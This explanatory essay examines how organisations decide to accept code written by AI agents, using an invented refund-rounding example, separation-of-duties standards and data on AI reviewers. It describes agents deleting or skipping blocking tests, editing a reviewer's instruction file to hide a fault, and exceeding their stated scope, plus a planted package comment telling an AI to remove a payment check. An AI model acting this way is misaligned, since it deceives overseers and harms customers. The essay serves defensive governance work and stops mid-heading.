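# Human acceptance decisions in AI-assisted software work: criteria, evidence, authority and limits on automation

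## What is an acceptance decision, and how does it differ from a permission, a test or a review?

An acceptance decision is the decision that a finished software change may take effect, with whatever risk remains in it. Organisations make this decision, often without naming it, each time programmers alter a payroll system, a booking site or a hospital's records. For most of the history of software, a person wrote the change, and the same person or a colleague decided that it could go live. Since about 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of the writing. An agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, using tools such as an editor, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and a code repository (where a team keeps its program and the program's history). Someone or something still has to decide that the agent's work may go into use, and people easily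 confuse that decision with the permissions, tests and reviews that happen close to it.

### One change, from request to use

In an invented example, an online shop has a program, the refund service, that calculates refunds for returned goods. When a customer returns only part of an order, the service rounds the refund up to the next cent. A set of three identical mugs costs $10.00, so each mug costs $3.33 and a third of a cent, and the service pays $3.34 for one returned mug. A customer who returns the mugs one at a time gets $10.02, two cents more than they cost. The shop asks an agent to stop the service from rounding up.

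The request is the task given to the agent. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a person can assign a written ticket to the company's own agent or describe the job in a chat. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, an automation can also start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, in which case nobody asked for that particular change that day.

The agent may next read the repository and propose a plan. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* advises the user to revise the plan until it matches what the user meant. For the shop, the plan might be to find the rounding rule, change it, add a test and leave everything else alone. The user can also skip this step and ask for finished code at once.

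The agent then edits the code on a branch, a separate line of the code base where changes affect nobody else. It works in a temporary computing environment, in a session that GitHub limits to 59 minutes. It can run tests there, which are small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for the shop would enter one returned mug and check that the result is $3.33.

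When the edits are ready, the agent or its user opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for checking. The pull request displays the diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Automated checks run on it, and if the team has made a check required, the change cannot proceed until that check passes. Reviewers read the diff, ask questions and send the work back for correction. Merging then adds the change to the shared code base but does not yet affect customers. Deployment puts the merged code into use on the computers that serve the shop's customers, and the refund service starts paying out different amounts. Some firms deploy automatically minutes after a merge, while others hold releases for a set day.

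Even a one-line edit could do harm. If the new rule drops the fraction of a cent, the customer with three mugs gets $9.99, and the shop keeps a cent it owes on every such order. The agent might decide that past refunds also need correcting and overwrite the database table that holds them, so that the shop's records no longer match what its bank paid. Or the quarterly tax report might use the same rounding code, in which case the edit would silently make unrequested changes to the figures the shop sends to the tax office.

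### What it means to accept a change

The closest official model of an acceptance decision comes from US government security practice. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *authorization to operate* as an official management decision. A senior official authorises the operation of an information system and explicitly accepts the risk to the organisation, to individuals and to others, on the basis of an agreed set of controls. One version of the definition uses the term "residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

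NIST's definition concerns whole systems and senior officials. The procedure would have to change for a software team that may merge dozens of changes in a day, but the idea behind it still applies. In an acceptance decision, someone with the authority to do so decides, on evidence agreed beforehand, that a specific version of a change may run, and accepts the remaining risk. It doesn't matter which button records the decision. At the shop, for example, the head of payments might decide that the new rounding rule may be used for payments to customers, knowing that nobody has tried it on orders in foreign currencies.

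**Permission** to act comes earlier than acceptance and covers less. An agent may pause to ask whether it can run a command, such as one that reads the shop's table of refunds, and the person who clicks yes allows only that action. A button labelled "Approve and run workflows" is easier to mistake for acceptance. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when the agent pushes changes to a pull request, the repository's workflows (scripted jobs that build and test the code) do not start by default until a person clicks that button. Workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, so someone should check the new code for danger before it runs. If an engineer at the shop sees that the diff leaves the workflow files alone and clicks the button, she has allowed the workflows to run, but nobody has yet accepted the new refund rule.

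Since March 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub Actions workflows run on Copilot coding agent's changes without a person's approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval delays test results. Skipping it removes a security precaution but does not affect the separate decision to accept the changes. The word "authorization" can obscure this distinction, because NIST's definitions of it include both a system entity's right to use a resource and a senior official's decision to accept risk.

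A passing test is evidence about the inputs it tries. The shop's test returns one mug, expects a refund of $3.33, and passes. The same code refunds $9.99 for three mugs returned one at a time, and no test covers the tax report. The shop could reasonably refuse this change even though every check passes. It could also accept the change if the finance department is content for customers to lose the odd cent. More testing would not resolve this, because someone first has to choose which amount is right.

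Review is closer to acceptance, so the two are confused more often. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* distinguishes three types of review: comment, approve, and request changes. A comment gives feedback without a verdict, and anyone who can read the repository may leave one. If the shop's accountant points out a misleading label, a programmer suggests a shorter formula, and the agent makes both corrections, then every comment has been addressed, but no one has decided whether to accept the work.

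GitHub defines the "approve" verdict as a signal that the changes are ready to merge. It counts as acceptance only where the organisation has given that reviewer the authority to accept that kind of change, and even then the recorded approval shows little about what the reviewer considered. Approvals are optional on GitHub unless a repository's administrators require them.

AI reviewers complicate this further. Since 1 September 2026, every review by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default, this assessment does not count toward merging, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do count, and can limit them to chosen files. If that setting is on and the repository requires one approval, a change can meet the requirement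 without a person reading the diff. If anybody accepted the change, it was the administrator, who did so in advance for a whole class of files, without seeing this refund rule.

That fits poorly with the subtitle of an essay GitHub published about a year earlier, which said developers "will always own the merge button". *Code review in the age of AI* described the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. The new feature is optional and still in public preview, so GitHub has not abandoned the contract, but a setting now determines whether it holds in a given repository.

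An AI review that raises no complaints is also weaker evidence than it looks. At the AI company Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on the firm's own model, Claude, reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective analysis, which found that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but about two thirds of those bugs would still have got through.

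Merging is a technical act that can happen without anyone making a decision at that moment. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a setting that anyone with write permission can turn on, which merges a pull request as soon as the required reviews and checks are complete. Suppose a developer at the shop turns it on one Friday afternoon, expecting the head of payments to look at the change over the weekend. A colleague from another team approves the formula, which satisfies the review requirement. The last check finishes that night, and the change merges before anyone with authority over refunds has seen it.

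The essay on code review names the developer who hits "Merge" as the person accountable for AI-written code. That answer works less well when the developer merges before the evidence is in. Acceptance can also come before the merge. For example, the head of payments may accept a change on the 28th and ask the team to hold the merge until the month's books have closed.

Separate controls already exist for permissions, tests and reviews. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), from a competing code host with a product to sell, recommends one control to set which tools an agent may use unassisted, another to block a change until it passes security and quality scans, and a third to set who must sign off before a merge. A firm can use all three without having specified who accepts the remaining risk.

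### Why agents make the distinction matter

Using these words loosely did less harm when people wrote the code. The author usually understood the change and could answer questions when refunds came out wrong three months later. A colleague might approve the change after little more than a glance, but that approval relied on the author's understanding. This mostly remained true with early AI assistants, which suggested code as the developer typed. The developer took or rejected each suggestion, so, as GitLab puts it, a person looked at every line before it shipped. An agent can now produce the whole change without anyone following the steps.

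When the agent's session ends, its temporary environment is deleted, but the commits (the saved changes) and the logs remain. GitHub presents this as an improvement on AI sessions in a developer's own editor, where decisions are "lost to time unless committed", and it is one. However, the logs only record actions. An engineer who wants to know why the agent chose to drop the fraction of a cent can open a new session and ask, and will get an interpretation of the code and the log. That interpretation may be good, but it is not a first-hand account from an author who has to answer for the choice.

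The person who requested the change may not be able to fill the gap. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on a study of Anthropic's workforce, which found that managers' commits had doubled and that employees outside engineering were increasingly writing and deploying code. Experienced staff also lose track of their work. Anthropic quotes one employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

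It is fair to object to treating agents as special, because human authors also forget, change jobs and write code they only half understand. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, the head of product at Gearset, a firm that sells software-release tools, argues that agents' changes should go through the same testing, review and approval as anyone else's, and meet the same standard whoever wrote them. He is right about the standard, but the existing steps developed around authors who could explain their work, and teams rarely wrote that down as a requirement. An agent's change can therefore pass every step without the understanding that used to accompany it.

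It is uncertain how much code this concerns, but at some large firms it is most of the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), stated in *Cloud Next '26* in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the code merged into its code base at more than 80% as of May 2026. Both firms sell these AI tools and produced the figures themselves. Pichai's "approved by engineers" could mean anything from a considered acceptance to a perfunctory click.

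The figures do not cover the whole industry, whose overall share has not been measured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article cites a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Pichai has since said in an interview that the percentage is no longer meaningful because AI now contributes to nearly every line that Google ships, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. The share of pull requests that begin with an agent is probably the better number for acceptance. On GitHub, that share rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

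At that volume, settling each question as it comes up is slow. Business Today relays a finding that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Questions are also settled late this way, because the agent has already chosen what "correct" meant by the time a finished change arrives. An organisation can instead decide before the agent starts what outcome it intends, what evidence it will require, and who may accept the result. It can also decide in advance which decisions stay with designated people, the limits within which a change may take effect without a new decision, and what happens to a case that does not fit. The shop's one-line request to stop rounding refunds up gives only a rough outcome.

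## Why should an agent not authorise its own output?

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the one who authorises it. Accountants faced the problem it addresses long before there was software to check. A clerk who can both add a supplier to the books and release payments can invent a supplier and pay himself, so firms give the two tasks to different people. This makes fraud harder, because a thief needs an accomplice, and it gives someone else a chance to catch honest mistakes. Both reasons may apply to an agent, even though it has no bank account and nothing to gain from fraud.

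### What the standards require

Security standards adopted the accountants' rule of separating duties, but their wordings differ in ways that matter when the author is a machine. Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has the most general wording. As reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, it requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separation, and then define access rights that support that separation. The organisation decides which duties to list, so a software team could comply without deciding whether programmers may approve their own changes.

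*NIST 800-53 AC-5*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reproduces NIST's discussion of separation of duties, which covers abuse of privileges and malicious acts that one person could commit without collusion. Violations can span several systems, according to the discussion. This is relevant to agents because one agent may hold credentials for the repository, the test service and the deployment tool at once.

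The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) applies to businesses that handle card data, which would include the online shop with the refund service. Someone other than the original author who knows secure coding and review techniques must review each code change, and management must approve it before release. "Management" can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so each change passes through three people.

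However, those conditions apply only to manual code review. The standard also permits automated review, which its rule about authorship does not cover. Under a literal reading, the shop could meet the review requirement by having a model review code that the same model wrote. The drafters probably had scanning tools in mind when they allowed automated review, and a scanning tool does not write the code it scans. The shop would still have to meet a separate requirement to divide roles between development and live systems so that only reviewed and approved changes go into use. The Council explains that this division helps catch errors and that "two people would need to collude in order to hide an activity".

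SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software against tampering, is stricter. At its highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two or more trusted persons, defined as humans whom the organisation has authorised, to agree to every change in a protected branch. A change uploaded by a trusted person therefore needs one other trusted person to review it, while a change uploaded by an agent needs two. Reviewers must also approve the final version, so any edits the agent makes in response to their comments need another review.

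SLSA lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a standing exemption. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories, and Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a program relies on. Such a robot must act only in explicitly defined contexts, and nobody must be able to influence its identity or code unilaterally. A general coding agent fits this definition badly because a single employee's instruction determines what it writes, even if no employee can change its code.

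### The argument in three premises

These standards assume human authors and give human reasons. The argument for applying the rule to an agent rests on three premises, and a reader can accept one and doubt another:

1. A second verdict adds assurance only so far as its errors differ from the author's.
2. An agent that judges its own work repeats its own misreading of the task, relies on the same context and remains exposed to the same planted instructions.
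3. Acceptance commits an organisation to consequences that an agent cannot answer for.

Suppose the shop's agent takes "stop rounding up" to mean "always round down", and writes a rule and a test to match. If it then checks the change against its understanding of the request, the change will pass, because the agent wrote it from that same understanding. The customer who returns the three mugs one at a time still loses a cent. A longer or more careful self-check would help only if it led the agent to question how it had read the request.

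Planted instructions are text that an attacker leaves where an agent will read it. A comment in an outside package might tell any AI system to remove a payment check and report the file as safe. An agent that obeys this comment while writing code is likely to obey it while reviewing the code too. Fraud is therefore a concern even though the agent has no motive for it, because the attacker has one and needs to deceive only one system if the agent approves its own code.

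The premise about consequences differs because it would hold even for an agent that never made a mistake. If the shop underpays ten thousand customers, it has to repay them and explain what happened, perhaps to a regulator. The company is liable whoever gave the approval, but somebody inside it still has to decide to take on that liability, and the company needs to be able to question that person, overrule them or take the job away from them. These measures mean little if an agent made the decision in a session that has since ended.

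### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second verdict is a matter of arithmetic. Let one checker miss a fraction *a* of faults and another miss a fraction *b*. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when a miss by one checker gives no information about the other, and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. The fraction that both miss is then:

P(both miss) = *ab* + *ρ* √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*))

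The product *ab* is what would slip through if the checkers erred independently, and the rest is the penalty for shared blind spots. If each checker misses 20% of faults, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. For 1,000 faults, of which the first checker alone would miss 200, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
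|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (4%) | 80% |
| 0.6 | 136 (13.6%) | 32% |
| 1 | 200 (20%) | none |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second checker is as good as before on its own, but it catches fewer than a third of the faults that got past the first. A much worse checker, one that misses 60% of all faults, could do better if its misses were independent of the first checker's. It would cut the number of undetected faults from 200 to 120. People are often weak checkers, but a mediocre human reviewer may still add more than a strong model that shares the author's habits, although plausible code can fool a person and a model in the same way.

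The formula also holds only if a single objection stops a change. If a team acts only when both checkers object, two independent checkers that each miss 20% of faults will together let 36% through, more than either would alone. Blocking on every objection also stops some sound changes, since some objections are wrong.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

The strongest version of the second premise, that a model will approve whatever it wrote, is false. Since February 2026, GitHub's coding agent has run Copilot's code review on its own changes before opening a pull request. According to @IT's *「AIが書いたコードはAIにレビューさせる」 GitHub Copilot コーディングエージェントがアップデート* (2026), the agent noticed in one session that its code for joining pieces of text was needlessly complicated, and simplified it. This single anecdote about tidiness doesn't show whether an agent would notice that it had misunderstood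 the task.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code and teams of Claude agents review nearly every pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the firm introduced these agents, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer admitted afterwards that they would not have caught it. Many of these findings are presumably faults that Claude found in code Claude had written. However, the number of comments does not measure how much the agents missed. Anthropic's retrospective analysis put that at about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents.

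GitHub has argued that a different model makes a better critic, because a model reviewing its own output still has the training data and blind spots that produced it. In April 2026 it released Rubber Duck, an experimental feature in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticises the work of an agent running on Claude. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) gives the results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. With GPT-5.4's criticism, Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between itself and the stronger Claude Opus. On long tasks that touched at least three files, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

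Rubber Duck caught some serious faults, including a scheduler that would have exited immediately without running any jobs. But the reported comparison is with Sonnet alone, so it does not isolate the benefit of using a different model. A second Sonnet might have caught some of the same faults, and GPT-5.4 may be better at these tasks.

GitHub describes a later experiment in a post of 30 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). The post starts with the case of reviewers whose errors are independent. If each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a particular bug, at least one of *n* reviewers finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 60%, two reviewers together find the bug 84% of the time and three find it 94% of the time. When GitHub ran one model repeatedly, it saw diminishing returns after the third run, because some bugs remain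 difficult for that model however many times it runs.

An average catch rate doesn't show whether repeating a review will help. A model that catches 60% of bugs might have a 60% chance of catching each bug on every review, so repeating the review would help a great deal. Or it might catch the same 60% every time and never catch the rest, so repeating the review would waste money. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

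GitHub then compared the best single-model set-up with the best combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, at the same budget of $3 per review. The single-model set-up caught 61.3% of critical bugs and the combination caught 66.2%. The gain was modest. Mixing the two firms' models cut the share of critical bugs missed by about an eighth, from 38.7% to 33.8%.

GitHub's results from live use also suggest that AI reviewers tend to miss the same issues. Its Balanced reviewing service runs three GPT-6.1 Sol reviewers, and another model checks and combines their findings. GitHub estimates that this service finds 61% of real issues. If the three reviewers erred independently, each would need to catch only about 27% of issues to reach that figure, and eight reviewers of the same quality would catch about 92%. GitHub's Max service runs eight reviewers, drawn from three models, and GitHub estimates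 that it finds 67%.

The gap between 92% and 67% is an imprecise measure of shared errors, because the combining model discards some true findings along with the false ones and the two services ran on different code. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) notes that GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, whereas the experiments for the cheaper services included outside pull requests. Even so, a gap of that size would be hard to explain unless the reviewers missed many of the same problems.

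The true overlap may be larger than these figures suggest. The $3 comparison used ReviewBench, GitHub's collection of 219 pull requests from public repositories. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub built the list of known issues from the findings of human reviewers, analysis tools and AI models, and from later corrections to the code. The list omits any bug that none of these sources revealed, so a blind spot shared by every model and person does not lower any score. GitHub's live estimates have the same weakness, because they count a miss only when another agent or a person found the issue.

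### Three ways to let an agent approve

The implications depend on what the agent may do. All three premises apply fully when an agent approves its own change in the same session and with the same understanding of the task. The self-review that Copilot's agent runs before it opens a pull request is useful for cleaning up the work, but treating it as an approval would count the author twice.

A second agent might approve the change instead. In August, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic AI reviews to pull requests that bots open, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. Administrators can let Copilot's approvals count toward merging. GitHub dismisses these approvals, as it would a person's, if anyone pushes new commits afterwards. This matches SLSA's requirement that reviewers approve the final version. GitHub's announcement of these approvals does not make clear whether Copilot may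 approve a change that Copilot's agent wrote. Anthropic's reviewing agents, by contrast, comment on pull requests but do not approve them.

The second agent's independence depends on which model it runs on and what it reads. Two products with different names may run on the same model. A reviewer that reads the shop's original request may notice that "stop rounding up" is ambiguous, but one that reads only the author's summary, "refunds now round down as requested", is much less likely to. Some separation is easy to get by starting the reviewer in a fresh session and withholding the author's explanation until the reviewer has reached a verdict.

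The risk is greater than in either of these cases when the agent can edit the tests or rules that decide whether its change passes. In June, GitHub (2026) let Copilot's reviewer take instructions from a file called AGENTS.md in the repository. Suppose the shop's agent adds a line to that file, perhaps as helpful documentation, stating that differences of less than a cent are intentional. If the reviewer reads the new version, the line gives it a reason to ignore the fault it should catch, even if it uses a different model from the agent. Agents also sometimes delete or skip tests that block their changes, which GitHub tells reviewers to treat as a warning sign, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026).

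An organisation can prevent much of this by stopping the agent from editing such files, or by requiring a person to approve any change to them. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes could leave AGENTS.md, the tests and the workflow files off the list of files it may approve. It would be a mistake to let the gate automatically approve changes to its own settings.

### May the person who asked for the change approve it?

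The hardest case for separation of duties is a person approving code she asked an agent to write. An engineer at the shop asks Copilot to fix the rounding, reads the result carefully and approves it. She did not write the code, and she knows better than anyone what she wanted. But if the repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count hers, and another reviewer must approve the pull request. GitHub's earlier wording explicitly applied this rule to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request.

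The rule makes most sense as a defence against fraud. Without it, an engineer who wanted to send refunds to her own account could have the agent write the code and then approve it herself, bypassing a control meant to involve two people. The rule also helps catch mistakes in the request. If an engineer forgot that the tax report uses the same rounding code when she made the request, she is likely to forget it again when she reads the diff.

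However, the requester is often the only person who can tell whether the agent understood the task, and a colleague who has to approve the change in her place may know less and review it less closely. The rule against her approving it is sound as long as nobody takes it to mean that her review is worthless. The team could ask her to confirm that the change does what she meant and ask someone else to authorise it. SLSA's wording doesn't exclude the requester, so she could count as one of the two people who review an agent's upload. SLSA would still require a second person, whereas a GitHub repository that requires one approval needs only the colleague's.

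The rule also has gaps. Two engineers can start agents on each other's behalf and approve the results. An agent that runs on a schedule has no requester that day whose approval GitHub could discount. And if GitHub allows Copilot's approvals to count for Copilot's own work, and an administrator enables this, a repository could refuse the approval of the engineer who requested the change but accept Copilot's, which would be contrary to the rule's purpose.

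### The case for replacing human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that mandatory human review has become redundant for most changes, including those made by agents. He bases his case on existing studies and presents no new data.

He begins with the purposes of review, which are to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its code is changing. He argues that agents can do all of this faster and at lower cost. An agent can consult the full test suite and the history of every function a change touches, while a human reviewer usually reads a diff. It can also fix what it finds, run the tests and work at any hour. As evidence of how quickly agents are improving, he cites SWE-bench, a test in which they try to resolve real problem reports from open-source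 projects. The share resolved by the best systems rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years.

He also argues that having agents write and people review is a dead end. The arrangement feels safer than it is, because people struggle to spot subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code and approve it when it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, the review queue grows, and the added time pressure makes this problem worse. Review also takes a lot of time. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. He argues that the defects only a person would catch are becoming too few to justify that time.

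Monperrus therefore proposes that an independent agent review what another agent wrote, and that people step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses an explicit risk threshold. He would leave some decisions to people:

- high-risk changes and new architectural choices
- code under regulation, where a named person must bear legal accountability
- changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to

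Everything else, including bug fixes, small features and updates to outside packages, could merge on an agent's sign-off.

This is a serious argument, and its point about queues is hard to answer for any team that insists on a careful human reading of every change, but some of the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can write a fix that passes a project's tests, not whether it can notice that a passing change does the wrong thing. The sceptical study of human review that he relies on most dates from 2015, well before anyone was reviewing agents' code. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, but GitHub redesigned its reviewing service around the observation that a reviewer may catch a bug on one pass and miss it on the next. He lists team awareness among the goals of review but does not argue separately that agents can provide it.

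More important, he requires the reviewing agent to be independent of the author, so he is not defending self-approval. He accepts separation of duties and disputes only whether the second party has to be human. We can therefore examine, premise by premise, how much a separate reviewing model achieves.

It does well on differing errors, though less well than the word "independent" suggests. Monperrus acknowledges that a model family may miss the same vulnerabilities it tends to write. He suggests running several agents, perhaps on different models, and requiring consensus before sign-off. GitHub's $3 comparison supports using different models but also shows how limited the gain can be. If consensus means that any objection blocks a merge, it would also hold up many sound changes, because between a quarter and a third of the reviewers' comments in GitHub's live trials did not point to real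 issues. GitHub's cheapest service, Lite, instead drops findings that too few of its four reviewers share. This reduces false alarms but can discard a real problem that only one reviewer found.

A separate model with a fresh session can also correct a misreading if the right reading is written down somewhere. At the shop, the finance department has yet to decide whether customers may lose the odd cent, so a second model can only guess, as the first one did. Monperrus would send such a case to a person because it depends on a requirement that no agent has seen. But the refund edit looks like an ordinary bug fix, which he would leave to agents. Someone has to notice that the edit should go to a person, and a reviewing agent that is confident in its guess will not report any uncertainty.

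Planted instructions also remain a problem, because the reviewing agent has to read the code, which may contain a comment that hijacked the agent that wrote it. A different model might not fall for the same wording, but an attacker who knows which models a team uses can write instructions for both. Monperrus describes this as an attack that does not exist for human reviewers and has no complete defence, and he advises organisations to plan for it.

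If whoever authorises a change must answer for its consequences, adding a second model does not help, because it cannot answer for the refunds either. Monperrus replies that organisations can govern agent review as they govern other automated gates, and that ethical scrutiny belongs in writing requirements and in monitoring after release. The comparison is fair, but a person still accepts the risk with those other gates, by deciding that changes which pass them may go into use and answering for that decision. An organisation can do the same with a reviewing agent, within limits that people set beforehand. At the shop, the head of payments would decide whether a change to the rounding of refunds may ever go live on an agent's sign-off.

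## How is the intended outcome fixed before the agent starts?

The request "Stop rounding refunds up" describes a code change but leaves open what refunds the shop's customers should get. An agent given only this request will decide that itself, often without mentioning it. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who noticed that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

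The shop can decide the intended outcome before the agent starts by writing an outcome statement. The statement includes the desired result, who it is for, and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions a change must meet to be accepted. It also covers what must not change, what is out of scope, and when the agent must stop and ask.

### The shop's request, before and after

| | Vague request | Repaired version |
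|---|---|---|
| Result | "Stop rounding refunds up." | Customers who return an order in parts get back exactly what they paid. |
| For whom | Not stated | Customers who pay in dollars |
| Criterion 1 | Not stated | For a $10.00 set of three mugs returned one at a time, the refunds are $3.33, $3.33 and $3.34. |
| Criterion 2 | Not stated | For every order, each refund is within one cent of the returned items' exact share of the price. Refunds never total more than the customer paid, and they total exactly that once everything is back. |
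| Criterion 3 | Not stated | The service calculates each refund within 200 milliseconds, for orders of up to 500 items. |
| Must not change | Not stated | The tax report for last quarter shows the same figures as before. |
| Out of scope | Not stated | Refunds the shop has already paid |
| Stop and ask | Not stated | If the agent cannot meet the criteria without editing code that another program uses, it stops and asks the head of payments. |

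*ClarEval* (2026), a test of how well coding agents ask about unclear tasks, makes clear tasks vague by leaving out the goal, removing a constraint, or replacing an exact term with a loose one. The shop's request has all three faults. It omits the goal, which is to stop paying customers more than they spent, and it omits a constraint, the tax report. "Rounding up" is loose because it doesn't settle what should happen to the fraction of a cent. To repair the request, the head of payments had to get the finance department to decide whether customers may lose the odd cent, and finance decided they may not.

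The repaired version leaves the method to the agent, but many teams specify at least part of it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 77.6% of specifications in active public repositories contain details of how to build the software. Some of that detail helps an agent that lacks local knowledge, but function and file names go out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if the intended result stays the same.

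Stating the scope can make an agent much less likely to exceed it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot in which Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt ended with a list of what was authorised and what was out of scope, the agent never went beyond the request. Without the list, it did so in 17.1% of runs. Written limits don't always hold, though. In ANCHOR, another test the paper cites, the best system satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints it received, and only 19.0% of tasks passed on every item. The shop would be wise to declare the table of past refunds out of scope and also remove the agent's write access to it.

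The stop condition is needed because agents don't reliably notice when they should ask. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), models struggled to tell well-specified tasks from underspecified ones. But an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes an early workflow at Salesforce in which agents sent engineers nearly every open question, including which command ran the tests. The team then separated lookups, which an agent can settle from the code, documentation or history, from judgements, which need a person. At the shop, finding the function that rounds refunds is a lookup, while deciding whether to risk editing code that the tax report also uses is a judgement.

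An instruction to stop is also weaker than a mechanism that stops the agent. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the main agent had instructions to halt whenever it found a change to a file that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks and halted in four. They also cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which a loop ran for 67 rounds when its 30-round limit was stated only in the prompt.

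### Criteria that can fail

A criterion is useful only if the team can describe a result that would fail it. "Refunds should be accurate" is not useful, because someone could call any rounding rule accurate. One team told Claudino and colleagues that it writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

A quick way to check the criteria is to apply them to the existing code. The current service pays $3.34 for the first mug and $10.02 for all three, so it fails the first two criteria, as it should. If it already met them, meeting them would not show that the new code had fixed the fault. The service does meet the speed limit, which is there to catch any slowdown the new code might cause. Pandey's team makes this check part of its workflow by confirming that new tests fail for the expected reason before the agent writes the code.

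Concrete examples appear to help agents more than general statements do. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran an agent 2,700 times on five programming tasks, varying how much of the specification it received. Without the worked scenarios, which gave a starting situation, an action and the expected result, the agent needed 7% more turns to finish. Removing the success criteria, which stated the same requirements in general prose, made no measurable difference.

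However, an example covers only one case. An agent could meet the first criterion by adding a special rule for $10.00 sets of three. The second criterion prevents this because it is a property, a statement that must hold for every order. Properties are harder to write than they look. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real fault in matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, where the edges of a chart cut off part of the data. If the specification only required every data point to lie inside the edges, an absurdly large chart would pass, so the paper's specification also requires each edge to touch a point.

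The refund property needs the same care. If it only required that refunds never total more than the customer paid, a service that refunded nothing would pass. If it also required refunds to equal the price once the customer had returned everything, the service could still pay nothing until the last mug arrived, which the one-cent rule prevents.

Limits on speed or cost need a number and the conditions under which it applies. Claudino and colleagues give the example of a network tool that must return results within five seconds for networks of up to 500 devices. The shop's limit of 200 milliseconds also needs an order size, because otherwise an agent could show that it meets the limit using an order for one mug. A team could similarly cap what the service spends on computing per thousand refunds.

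### Goals that need a judgement at the end

Some of what the shop wants will not fit this form. The refund email should explain the odd cent clearly, and the rule should seem fair to a customer who returns one mug and keeps two. The code should also suit the shop's plan to sell in Japan, where prices have no cents. The team could set a measurable substitute, such as a 40-word limit for the email, but the agent could meet that limit with an email that still confuses people.

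For such goals, the statement can name the person who will judge the result and what that person will look at. For example, the head of customer service might read the new email alongside three sample refunds and decide whether a customer would understand it. This gives the agent a less precise target than a number would, but everyone knows from the start that passing the tests will not be enough for acceptance.

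Zietsman (2026) proposes in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that teams check whatever they can with executable specifications and use AI review only for the structural and architectural faults that remain. An AI reviewer may well notice that code will be awkward to extend, but it cannot tell how committed the shop is to Japan unless someone has written that down. The shop also decides what counts as fair to customers.

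### Approving a specification before any code exists

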